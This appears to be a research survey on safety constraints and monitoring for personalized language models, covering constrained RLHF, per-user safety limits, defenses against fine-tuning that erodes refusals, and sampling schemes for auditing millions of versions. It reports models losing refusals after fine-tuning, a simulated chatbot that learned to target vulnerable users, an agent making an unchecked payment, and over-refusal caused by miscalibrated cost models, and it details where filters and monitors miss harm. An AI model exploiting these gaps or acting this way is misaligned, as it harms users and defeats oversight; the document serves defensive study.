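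With δ set to 10%, HC-RLHF released no unsafe models in 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B. This result fits the theorem but is a weak test, since a true failure rate just under 10% would still produce 30 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. In a second experiment, on Llama-3.2-3B, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. The researchers ran each method once per limit. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29.

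The guarantee covers only the average, and it assumes users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts could become more common after release, or people could rephrase them to avoid detection.

### Better cost models and a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model is unreliable. For k answers to a prompt, it learns from k safety labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. When two answers are both harmless, the model still has to score one higher, and it may push that score above zero, into the unsafe range. Alarming words also distort its scores. In one example, the model marked an answer unsafe even though it declined to explain lock picking and suggested a locksmith.

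A classifier trained on 2,500 labeled examples replaced the old cost model. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the old cost model accepted only 94 as safe. The classifier accepted 786, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The old model therefore erred mostly on the side of caution, which would make a policy trained on it refuse too much.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the changing λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average breaks the limit:

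maximize E[r] − λ·max(E[c] − d, 0)

If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε, because exceeding it by more would incur a penalty larger than any possible gain in reward. For example, with rewards between 0 and 2, λ = 20 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. A provider that clips every user's reward to the same range could use one λ for all users, as long as it applies the penalty to each user's average separately. The experiments used a moderate λ chosen by trial, so the trained models may not meet the theorem's bound.

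In 1,172 comparisons, people found the new method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's 677 times and less harmless 455 times. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the new method gave 106 safe answers, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. The second result is less convincing because the cost model used to train the new policy also scored the answers.

### Updates that do not settle

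The changing λ can also make training unstable. λ rises while the model is too harmful, and it may stay high after the harm has fallen, which makes the model overcautious. When λ comes back down, harmful answers can return. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple game in which one player changes x to raise a product and the other changes y to lower it.

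The solution for the product x·y is x = y = 0. If the players start at a distance of 1 and both take steps of size 0.1, each update multiplies their distance from it by about 1.005. After 1,000 updates, they are about 145 times as far away and still circling the solution. Standard theory for constrained training guarantees only that the average over all updates approaches the solution, but a provider deploys the last model.

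Li, Ju and Shroff's remedy is an "optimistic" update, which predicts the next change to the policy and to λ, then corrects both using the prediction. They prove that the last policy converges to the solution if training can assign any probabilities to the answers. For a neural network, they prove only that it comes close, with an error that depends on the quality of the estimates and on what the network can represent.

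### Cheaper methods

Safe RLHF needs reinforcement learning with several models in memory. SafeDPO avoids this by changing the preference pairs, as *BSO* (2026) describes. Each answer is labeled safe or unsafe, and if the preferred answer in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them so that the safe answer is preferred. It also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the original constraint. Other methods, such as C-DPO, keep the constraint explicit. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, C-DPO adjusts a multiplier like λ during DPO training.

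Like MODPO, SafeDPO would offer little protection if a provider used it only on one person's preference pairs. If every answer in those pairs is safe, SafeDPO swaps no answers, so the provider would have to add pairs about harmful requests.

LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), the newest of these methods, leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts and score them for reward and cost. They then search for the λ at which the expected cost just meets the limit. A higher λ never raises the expected cost of the ideal policy, so they can find this value by repeatedly halving the range. In use, the model generates several answers and returns the one with the highest r − λ·c. If λ is instead applied token by token, the theory no longer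 guarantees that the expected cost meets the limit.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. On 1,024 test prompts, automatic scoring models rated the chosen answers as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. With λ = 0, the answers were very harmful, while λ = 2 reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. Safe RLHF still balanced helpfulness and safety best of all the methods.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, the choice of λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues think this judge confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the choice of λ may also raise scores from this kind of scoring model more than it improves the answers.

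### Why a limit on the average can fail some users

Suppose that 99% of users have versions of a model that give harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests, and the other 1% have versions that do so for 50%. The average rate is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.995%, so the provider meets a 1% limit on the average. Yet among a million users, 10,000 have a version that has lost much of its safety training. If all users send the same number of harmful requests, those 10,000 receive just over half of all the harmful answers.

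Training can produce this kind of outcome by itself if all users share one λ. Suppose the safety-trained model π_0 complies with 1% of harmful requests, β is 0.5, and the safety cost is 3 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. For 99% of users, the personal reward is the same for both responses. For the other 1%, it is 4 points higher for the harmful answer. The provider limits the average cost to 0.03, equivalent to a harmful-response rate of 1%.

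Under the formula for π_u, each user's log-odds of a harmful answer change by (Δ_user − 3λ)/0.5. With λ = 0.3, the average rate of harmful answers is 0.998%, which is within the limit. But 99% of users get harmful answers 0.17% of the time, and the other 1% get them 83% of the time. So most of the harmful answers the shared limit allows go to the users whose rewards favor harm most.

If each user has their own limit and λ, the same 1% of users need λ = 4/3 to return to the original 1% rate, and everyone else needs no penalty. A user with a gap of 10 would need λ = 10/3. Unlike a fixed weight, a personal λ can increase enough to offset any finite preference, though this still depends on the cost model detecting the harmful answers.

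### Limits on the worst answers

Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), which compares the new model's whole range of harm scores with the reference model's. Ideally, the new model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given score. A provider can also give more weight to the highest scores, for example by considering only the average of the worst few percent. The paper reports that RAD made answers more harmless than Safe RLHF did, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, with competitive helpfulness.

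The constraint used in training is weaker than the ideal one. It sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, and requires the new model's improvements to add up to at least a set minimum. Ranks where the new model is worse don't count against it. A large improvement in ordinary answers could therefore satisfy the constraint even if the worst answers became worse, unless the provider gives the worst answers most of the weight.

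Looking at the worst answers also doesn't show which users receive them. If 0.995% of all answers are harmful, the worst 1% of answers look the same whether the harm is spread evenly or falls mostly on a few users. The provider has to apply the measure to users instead, by calculating the share of each user's answers that are harmful and averaging the highest 1% of those shares. In the first example, that average is 50%.

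### What each kind of limit requires

The table applies five possible limits to the first example, with a maximum harmful-response rate of 1% for each of the first four.

| Limit applies to | Result | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average over all users | Met, at 0.995% | One sample of answers from all users |
| The worst 1% of users | Broken, at 50% | Separate rates for a large sample of users |
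| Each user's average | Broken for 1% of users | A separate test of every version |
| Each request, for each user | Broken for at least 1% of users | Many answers to every test request from every version |
| Every single answer | Broken for many users | A check on each answer before the user sees it |

Testing every version is expensive but feasible. To be 95% confident that a version gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time, the provider needs 299 test answers, none of them harmful. A version with a true rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time, so in practice the test would have to be larger and allow a few harmful answers.

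The number of users also matters. If a million versions each gave harmful answers 1% of the time, about 50,000 would pass the 299-answer test by luck. Requiring 1,375 harmless answers, less than five times as many, would reduce that to about one, so greater confidence takes relatively little extra testing.

A limit on the rate of harmful answers to each request is much harder to meet than a limit on the average rate, but a model can have a low average and still answer some requests harmfully every time. For example, a version that averages 1% across 500 test requests might always answer five of them harmfully.

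Which requests are tested matters as much as how many. If only one in 1,000 of a user's ordinary requests is harmful, a version that complies with every harmful request still gives harmful answers only 0.1% of the time. The test should therefore include the same set of harmful requests for every user, as well as each user's own traffic.

Sampling cannot show that a version of a model will never give a harmful answer. Pandit and colleagues also avoid making "never gives a harmful answer" a training goal, because they expect training against the single worst answer to be brittle. A separate classifier that checks each answer comes closer to ensuring this, but it blocks only the harm it recognizes.

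### Has anyone combined personal rewards with a shared limit?

Nobody appears to have trained policies on rewards learned from individual people under a shared safety limit, and then tested whether each version met it. The closest formulation comes from Li, Ju and Shroff, whose theory covers this problem:

maximize E[w₁·R₁ + … + w_K·R_K] − β·KL(π ‖ π_0), subject to E[R_j] ≥ 0 for every safety reward R_j

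The weights w represent one user's priorities among qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. The safety rewards can stay the same for everyone, with the minimum standard subtracted from each reward. Solving the problem separately for each user's weights gives every user their own policy and λ values, so the safety limit applies to each user's average.

The user's reward here is a weighted average of common rewards, as in LoRe. A provider could therefore use LoRe to learn the common rewards and each user's weights, and then add the safety constraints. However, every user would need a separate training run.

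LARA suggests a method that needs less computation. Its search for λ uses only answers from the original model, so a provider could generate those answers and score their harm once, then reuse them for everyone. For each new user, the provider would only need to score the same answers with that person's reward model and repeat the search. But the estimate would be poor for rare harms. If π_0 gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a few samples per prompt will include hardly any, even though a strong user preference could make such answers common in a policy trained on that user's reward model. Picking the best of a few samples carries less risk because it can't make rare answers much more common.

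### The case for fixed limits

Someone has to choose the standard that a safety constraint enforces. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes "bounded personalization", in which users can change many behaviors but a core of safety rules stays the same for everyone. The argument for personalization starts from the fact that an average can serve many people badly. For example, if 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a model trained on the majority view will suit the 40% poorly. Gârbacea also cites Kirk and colleagues (2023) for the view that adapting to people respects their freedom to define their own values.

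The proposal sorts behaviors into three groups. Users may freely adjust style, tone, length, format and technical level. Personalization on value-laden or emotionally charged topics needs safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harmful content must stay the same whatever the user prefers. The main reason for treating these groups differently is that a preference for blunt language mostly affects the person who holds it, while instructions for a weapon can be used to hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

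Fixed limits also make it easier to hold providers accountable. If every user has a different model with different rules, outsiders can't easily check whether the provider treats people fairly or keeps its promises. Gârbacea answers this objection to personalization by arguing that models can share a common set of rules and still differ in style.

The three groups make the boundary look clearer than it is. Gârbacea's general principle protects other people, but the list of fixed rules also covers content that could harm the user. A request for help with an extreme diet or a risky bet mainly affects the person who makes it, so the user would decide under the principle but might not under the fixed rules.

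Letting users adjust tone can also affect behavior that is supposed to stay fixed, as the loss of accuracy in the warmth experiment showed. A rule that allows any tone but requires accuracy is not enough by itself, so the provider has to measure accuracy again after changing the tone.

A deeper objection to the fixed rules follows from Gârbacea's own argument that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral. Gârbacea also argues that current preference data comes mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. A universal definition of harm has to combine people's judgments too, so by this argument it isn't neutral either. The objection is weak against a ban on helping with terrorism, which nearly everyone would accept, but stronger against rules about sex, religion or politics.

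### The case for limits that depend on authorization

Some professionals need information for their work that could be dangerous in other people's hands. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a Nipah virus sample, which a model might reasonably refuse to answer for the public but answer for a vaccine researcher. It proposes that the provider check a professional's credentials and then relax refusals only in the approved field. The provider would keep the adapters that relax refusals on its own servers, so users couldn't copy or alter them.

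This replaces the single limit d in the constraint with a limit d(u,j) for each user u and type of harm j. An authorized chemist would have a looser limit for chemistry and the ordinary limits for everything else. Limits could also be stricter than usual, because Tan and colleagues' definition includes requests that are harmless for most people but unsuitable for a particular user.

The difficulty is keeping the change within the approved field. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on expert questions about chemical, biological and computer security, and on general harmful requests. The table shows how often the model refused.

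| Authorized field | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

The method did much better than the main alternative tested, but refusals still weakened outside the approved field. With authorization for chemistry, the share of biology questions that the model did not refuse rose from 7% to about a quarter. With authorization for cybersecurity, the share of general harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.7% to 14.8%. Not every answer would help someone planning harm, but a security professional shouldn't receive a model that is more willing to help with violence or hate.

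Authorization also creates risks that no training method can remove. People can steal or share accounts, and a qualified person can misuse the information. A provider can reduce these risks by making permissions narrow and temporary, and by refusing some requests no matter who makes them. If users could authorize themselves, for instance by claiming to be doctors, the limits would protect almost nobody.

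Some researchers prefer not to judge the user. Pandit and colleagues labeled any answer that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, and left the question of intent for future work. That rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it denies legitimate professionals the help that Tan and colleagues want to provide.

### Cultural differences

The argument for cultural variation is that people disagree about what counts as harm, as well as about who can be trusted with harmful content. The 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF include child abuse and terrorism, but also adult content and controversial political topics. A discussion that is ordinary in one country may be offensive or illegal in another. Gârbacea notes that acceptable content varies greatly between cultures, so one worldwide standard can impose the norms of the people who supplied the training data.

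However, people within a country or religion disagree. A limit based on the majority's views could prevent a gay teenager or a religious dissenter from getting information that the same model gives people elsewhere. A government could also describe censorship as respect for local culture. These are reasons to let cultural settings control tone and some sensitive content, but not factual accuracy or access to information people need for their safety.

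### Who decides?

So far, the people who build AI systems have mostly set the safety constraints. For Safe RLHF, a data company tested about 200 candidate labelers and kept the 70 who agreed with the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The researchers then accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample they checked. This is sensible quality control, but it means the safety limit in Safe RLHF largely reflects the researchers' view of harm.

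In *PALETTE*, the provider verifies credentials and decides what each credential allows. A provider that charges professionals for access would have a financial reason to approve them leniently. Licensing bodies or employers could confirm who is qualified, but the provider would still have to decide which answers each qualification justifies.

Gârbacea proposes open deliberation about the fixed rules, a way for people to contest them, and independent audits, and compares this to legal systems, which make binding rules for people with different values. This would be more legitimate than leaving everything to the company, but Gârbacea does not say who would take part or who would settle remaining disagreements.

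Individual users have a stronger claim to decide about risks that fall mainly on themselves than about risks to other people. But that claim depends on the user choosing deliberately, and a user whose reward model has drifted toward riskier answers may not know that anything changed.

Safety limits that vary by user are harder to audit, whoever sets them. If an auditor finds a version of a model that answers questions about dangerous chemicals, the safety training may have failed, or the provider may have permitted those answers for that user. The auditor can tell which only if the provider records each user's permissions and shares the records.

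## Can the safety layer be protected from a user's update?

A provider can protect a model's refusals fairly well. Several recent defenses bring the harmful-response rate after fine-tuning back to its original level or below, often with little loss of usefulness. However, most of the evidence comes from single updates, and much of it from deliberately harmful data or narrow classification tasks. A provider with millions of personalized versions would make small updates repeatedly, so it would need a defense that costs little per user and keeps small losses of safety from adding up. Researchers have done much less to protect honesty.

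### Hardening the shared model and screening the data

Ideally, the shared model would resist later changes by itself, so the provider could protect it once for all users. Developers can harden a model by simulating small disturbances to its weights or activations during safety training and teaching it to refuse harmful requests despite them. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two such methods, which need no access to users' data and no extra computation when the model answers requests. In tests on Llama-2-7B with partly harmful training data, no single method was best overall.

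Hardening can also have very little effect. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used 300 harmful requests with harmful answers to fine-tune five models that can write code. The models then gave harmful answers to 95.1% of test requests, or 93.9% if the researchers had first hardened them with an early method called Vaccine. Training on a user's ordinary preferences would be a much milder challenge, so hardening might work better there.

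The provider can also screen each user's training data. Because toxicity filters miss harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) screens examples by how they would change the weights. The examples it removed included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and direct answers to coding tasks, which a human reviewer would probably have kept. But screening is unlikely to be enough, since in Guo and colleagues' experiments even the Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data weakened refusals.

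### Adding safety to each training step

In DPO, the reference model restrains the update only on the user's own prompts, so a defense during training has to add harmful requests from elsewhere. The simplest way is to mix in safety examples, but in Qi and colleagues' experiments this only partly restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compares more elaborate methods from research on how networks forget old tasks while learning new ones.

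One of these, A-GEM, changes the direction of each training step. It computes the gradient of the loss on the user's data, g_user, and the gradient of the loss on stored safety examples, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, the step would increase the safety loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

g_user ← g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] · g_safe

To a first approximation, the corrected step leaves the loss on the stored examples unchanged, but this is not guaranteed for harmful requests that differ from them.

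The most successful method was dark experience replay (DER). Before personalization, the provider stores harmful requests along with the safe model's logits z, the raw scores that it gives each possible next token. Training then minimizes

L = L_user + λ · E‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

where L_user is the loss on the user's data and f_θ(x) is the current model's logits. The stored logits record how strongly the safe model favored each word, which the text of a refusal alone does not. Alssum and colleagues tested three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on math, sentiment classification and code. DER reduced harmful answers more than the other methods and preserved performance on the tasks.

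SAFEHOLD, the defense that Tian and colleagues propose, needs only eight stored requests. It protects the whole refusal, because a refusal's opening words can be misleading after harmful training. In one test, a model put a probability of at least 90% on opening with a refusal for 32 harmful requests, but went on to give harmful content for 22 of them. SAFEHOLD works as follows:

1. The provider picks eight harmful requests, writes one refusal that fits them all, and records the safe model's probabilities for the first token of each answer.
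2. At each training step, the program computes the ordinary loss on one of the user's examples.
3. It computes the KL divergence between the current model's first-token probabilities on the eight requests and the recorded ones.
4. It computes a second safety loss, which is high if the current model finds any part of the full refusal unlikely.
5. It adds the three losses, with weights of 1, 0.6 and 1, and updates the adapter once.

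The table shows averages over the five models after 600 steps on the harmful data. The third column covers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Version | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Coding tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original models | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| No defense | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| LiSA, the best earlier defense | 47.4% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| SAFEHOLD, KL term only | 71.9% | 13.6% | 36.7% |
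| SAFEHOLD, full refusal only | 43.3% | 5.8% | 40.7% |
| SAFEHOLD | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

SAFEHOLD left the models safer than they were originally, so it acts partly as extra safety training. The KL term did little by itself, and raising its weight did not reliably help. For Llama-3.1-8B, going from 0.6 to 1.5 cut the rate of harmful answers from 76.7% to 47.2%, but going to 3 increased the rate to 92.4%.

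The full method is also sensitive to its settings. With DeepSeek-Coder, the rate was 34.8% when the full-refusal loss had a weight of 1, but 69.7% at half that weight and 59.2% at double. A provider that must use one setting for every user could easily get worse results than the table shows. Oddly, models trained to comply with harmful requests refused 59% of the harmless ones, which is a reason to treat that column with caution.

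### Correcting a finished update

A provider can also let the user's training run normally and correct the adapter afterwards. Safe LoRA (2024) is an early example. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that Safe LoRA subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version and treats the difference as a safety subspace. If an adapter's update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, Safe LoRA uses the projection instead. The correction requires no data or training.

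Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, tested Safe LoRA on adapters trained with 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. It cut Gemma-3-4B's harmful-response rate from 48.9% to 4.0%, but Llama-3.2-3B's rate was 62.1% with it and 60.6% without it. Their own method shrinks the suspect parts of an update instead of removing them:

1. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's and finds the main input and output directions of the difference.
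2. It splits the adapter's update into four parts: one inside both sets of directions, two inside only one set, and one inside neither.
3. It keeps the first part unchanged and multiplies each other part b by 1/(1 + λ_b), where λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05·E_total). Each E is a squared size, and E_in belongs to the part that it keeps.
4. It compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

For example, if the first part has a squared size of 1 and the others have 1, 1 and 7, the denominator is 1.5. The method then keeps 60% of each small part and 18% of the large one.

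CSULoRA cut the harmful-response rate to 1.7% for Llama and 1.4% for Gemma, both below the original rates. Llama's instruction-following score fell from 83.0% to 79.2%, still above the 73.6% it had before fine-tuning, and Gemma's rose slightly. The researchers counted any answer without a recognizable refusal phrase as harmful, and they did not test whether the models refused harmless requests.

It isn't clear why this works, because CSULoRA preserves roughly the directions that Ponkshe and colleagues found were not specific to safety. Some of the benefit may come from making the update smaller, which would fit Kim and colleagues' results. But CSULoRA doesn't limit an update's size, because the shrinking factors depend only on the proportions between its parts. If the original update were ten times larger, the corrected one would be too. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe the safety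 subspace as a proxy and say the method offers no formal guarantee.

### Adding a shared safety adapter

A provider can add a second adapter for safety and leave the user's adapter unchanged. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) slightly weaken a copy of the safe model and train an adapter on it to restore the safe model's behavior. They keep the adapter only in the layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. The provider can then add it to any personalized version of the same base model and use a few safety examples to set its strength, with one number per layer.

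Fine-tuning five models on four harmless classification tasks raised the average harmful-response rate from 32.2% to 39.9%. SafeGene lowered it to 28.4% without reducing accuracy. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the adjustment for each model raised the rate by only about 1.4 points. A provider could therefore add the same safety adapter to every user's version without further training.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the measured harmful-response rate depends heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge put this rate at 42.9% before SafeGene and 32.5% after. A second judge, which rated a sample of 2,400 answers, found 3.3% harmful before and 0.5% after.

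Safety adapters also seem to interfere little with a model's other abilities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA3.1-8B only on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Training an adapter reduced the model's harmful-response rate on disguised requests from 18.3% to 0.5%, while its general-knowledge score fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. When they trained all the weights on the same data, the knowledge score fell to 9.3%. They attribute the difference to the adapter's changes being nearly at right angles to the main directions of the original weights.

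A provider can keep adding safety in this way. As Mou and colleagues added new kinds of attack over three rounds of training, LLaMA's rate on the disguised requests fell to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, but they did not personalize the model between rounds. A safety adapter at right angles to the original weights may still overlap with a user's adapter, and the user's adapter could then counteract the safety adapter.

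### Filters outside the weights

A user's preferences cannot change a separate classifier, but the classifier can still miss harmful requests. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta. Llama Guard 4 failed to flag 6.7% of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, from Qi and colleagues' study, and 53.6% of the requests in another collection, BeaverTails.

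A harmful request has to get past both the filter and the model's own refusals. Fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B answered 22.2% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully. If the model is equally likely to answer requests the filter misses and requests it catches, adding the filter would cut this to about 1.5%, below the original model's 4%. For BeaverTails, the same calculation gives 12%, three times the original rate. An independent filter can compensate for weakened refusals, but only for the kinds of harm it detects.

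HyperSafe builds a small classifier for each fine-tuned model:

1. The developers fine-tune a base model on 18 datasets. For each version, they train a side network that reads the model's activations and detects harmful requests.
2. They train another network, the hypernetwork, to predict the side network's weights from the version's average activations.
3. For a new version, they run 50 prompts to measure its activations, and the hypernetwork produces a side network in one pass.
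4. The side network scores each request. The system refuses the ones it considers harmful, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

HyperSafe cut average harmful-response rates from 19–31% to about 0.1% on 12 datasets not used to train the hypernetwork. Average task accuracy fell by less than one point, though one instruction-following score dropped from 37.8% to 34.4%. These accuracy tests don't measure how often models with HyperSafe refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

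Aliev and colleagues report that HyperSafe far outperformed Llama Guard, but the figures they compared seem to measure different things. Llama Guard's 53.6% on BeaverTails is higher than the rate of harmful answers from any of the unprotected LLaMA models, so it must count harmful requests that Llama Guard missed. HyperSafe's figures match its rates of harmful answers, which the model's own refusals also lower.

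HyperSafe is less independent of a user's update than a general classifier is, because the update changes the activations it reads. It also checks only the request, so it could miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking message, such as encouragement for a user who mentions wanting to drink. A classifier that reads the answer might catch this.

### Small losses over many updates

Frequent updates can weaken the KL penalty even if its strength β never changes. Suppose a provider trains on the same user reward every week, each time with last week's model as the reference. After k rounds, the ideal policy is

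π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(k·r_u(x,y)/β)

If each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference, k rounds give the same result as one round with a penalty k times weaker. For example, if the shared model π_0 complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, and the user's reward for complying exceeds that for refusing by 0.2β, where β is the penalty strength, one round raises compliance to 0.12%, but 52 weekly rounds raise it to 97%. If the provider keeps π_0 as the reference in every round, compliance stays at 0.12%. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, but always using the shared model as the reference is a simple precaution.

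The same applies to rejecting bad updates. If a provider accepts any version whose harmful-response rate is at most half a percentage point above last week's, the rate can rise by 26 points in a year. Comparing each version with the shared model prevents this. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly defines a limit on how far a model may drift. Because enforcing this limit directly takes a lot of computation, the method filters out the training examples that speed up the drift.

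The defenses also differ in how much work they require for each personal update.

| Defense | Work for each update |
| --- | --- |
| Hardened shared model | None |
| General classifier | None, but it must check every request |
| SafeGene without adjustment | Add one stored adapter |
| CSULoRA | A matrix calculation for each layer |
| HyperSafe | 50 prompts and one pass through the hypernetwork |
| SAFEHOLD | Eight extra sequences at every training step |
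| Testing and rejecting | At least 299 test answers to show a rate below 1% |

If a million users each had weekly updates, testing alone would take about 300 million answers a week. HyperSafe needs little computation, but its side network has 3–4% as many parameters as the main model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 240 to 320 million parameters, several times as many as in a typical adapter. The provider would therefore have to store a large file for each user or keep regenerating it.

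A shared safety adapter combined with an independent classifier looks like the most practical choice, because neither needs training for each user. It is still unclear how well the adapter would work over time. Wang and colleagues designed SafeGene for models that change repeatedly but tested it on separate tasks, not on successive updates to one model.

### Adapters merged from other users' adapters

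Some systems avoid training a full adapter for every user. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MTA*, build each user's version from a shared bank of adapters:

1. The system groups users with similar histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each group, called the anchor.
2. For a new user, it finds the two anchors with the most similar histories and averages their adapters, weighted by similarity. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give weights of 57% and 43%.
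3. It merges the average into the base model, freezes the result and trains a very small adapter, for example of rank 4, on the new user's few examples.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with users who had short histories. The merged models' titles for scholarly papers scored 0.529 for word overlap with the users' real titles, compared with 0.484 for a full adapter trained on each user's data alone. These scores measure fit to the user, not whether the merged models still refuse harmful requests.

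Merging makes some defenses more practical, since a provider could use a resource-intensive method such as SAFEHOLD on a few hundred anchors instead of millions of users. But if one anchor's adapter weakens the model's refusals, every user matched to that anchor is partly affected. Adapters that pass a safety test alone can also fail when merged. *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behavior to a particular adapter and to audit its safety. Testing every combination would take a lot of work, since even 100 anchors make 4,950 pairs, before counting different weights and each user's own small adapter.

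### Honesty, memory and steering

Almost all of these experiments measure harmful answers to harmful requests, so they would miss a loss of honesty like the one in the warmth experiment. DER could in principle store questions that contain false beliefs, along with the shared model's logits for the correct answers. But honesty would be harder to cover than refusal, because every false belief needs its own correction, whereas SAFEHOLD can use the same refusal for all eight of its requests.

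The experiments on SAFEHOLD, CSULoRA, SafeGene and HyperSafe trained models on answers to imitate, not on personal preferences, so none tested a defense against preference pairs in which a user had given refusals low ratings.

Defenses that act on the weights also can't stop a personal reward from overriding refusals at decoding time, or a memory in the prompt from changing the model's answers. For this reason, the remedy tested on PS-Bench acts on the prompt. A separate classifier that doesn't receive the memories would not be affected by a user's hiking trips, but it could still miss an agent's mistakes, such as the unchecked payment in *The Memory Trap*. Preventing those mistakes requires a check on the action itself, such as a payment tool that requires the user's approval regardless of what is in the agent's notes.

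## What would a provider have to monitor across millions of personalized versions?

A provider can learn very little about the effects of personalization from an average over all users. Suppose the shared model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and personalization lowers that to 90% for one version in a hundred. The average falls by only 0.09 percentage points, to 98.91%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 200,000 test answers from before the change and as many from after it. If it had a million users, it still would not know which 10,000 had the worse versions.

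Testing each version separately would identify the unsafe ones, but with a million users, it would take about 300 million test requests to show that each version gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time. Each version needs about 300 requests because zero failures in n independent requests rule out a failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take ten times as many. A provider can manage with far fewer requests, but each way of reducing the number relies on an assumption about where the failures are.

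### Ways to test less

The provider could look only for badly damaged versions instead of trying to prove that every version is safe. Suppose damaged versions fail 10% of probes and healthy ones fail 1%. The provider gives every version 30 probes and flags any version that fails at least one. This flags 96% of the damaged versions and 26% of the healthy ones. Only the flagged versions then get 100 new probes, and five or more failures confirm a problem.

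If 10,000 of a million versions are damaged, the two rounds require about 57 million answers, find about 9,300 of the damaged versions, and wrongly flag about 900 healthy ones. This many answers is enough only when the damage is severe. The same procedure would have only an 11% chance of catching a version that fails 3% of probes.

Another option is to test the riskiest versions most. Warning signs could include an adapter that has moved far from the shared model, many poorly rated refusals, or memories that record standing permissions. If a risk score placed 80% of the damaged versions among the top 5% of users, 15 million probes would cover 8,000 of the 10,000 damaged versions. This assumes that the provider knows what makes a version risky. The simulated chatbot that learned to target vulnerable users could recognize them by a favorite color, which no sensible risk score would include.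 The provider should therefore also test a random sample of the versions with low risk scores. A sample of 1,500 would have a 96% chance of including at least one damaged version.

Shared components take much less work to test because there are few of them. A provider may have one base model, one memory system and a few hundred shared adapters, and can run thousands of probes on each. But testing them separately assumes that parts that are safe alone stay safe together, which may not be true when adapters are merged or combined with memories.

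Monitoring takes the least testing when each user's reward is a weighted average of common rewards, as in LoRe. The provider trains and tests a policy for each extreme case, an imaginary user who puts all the weight on one common reward. With 50 common rewards, that takes only 15,000 probes. Under the formula for π_u, these tests would be enough if every request had one possible refusal and one possible harmful answer. Each user's log-odds of a harmful answer would then be a weighted average of the extreme users' log-odds, so no user's version could be more likely to give a harmful answer than the worst extreme user's.

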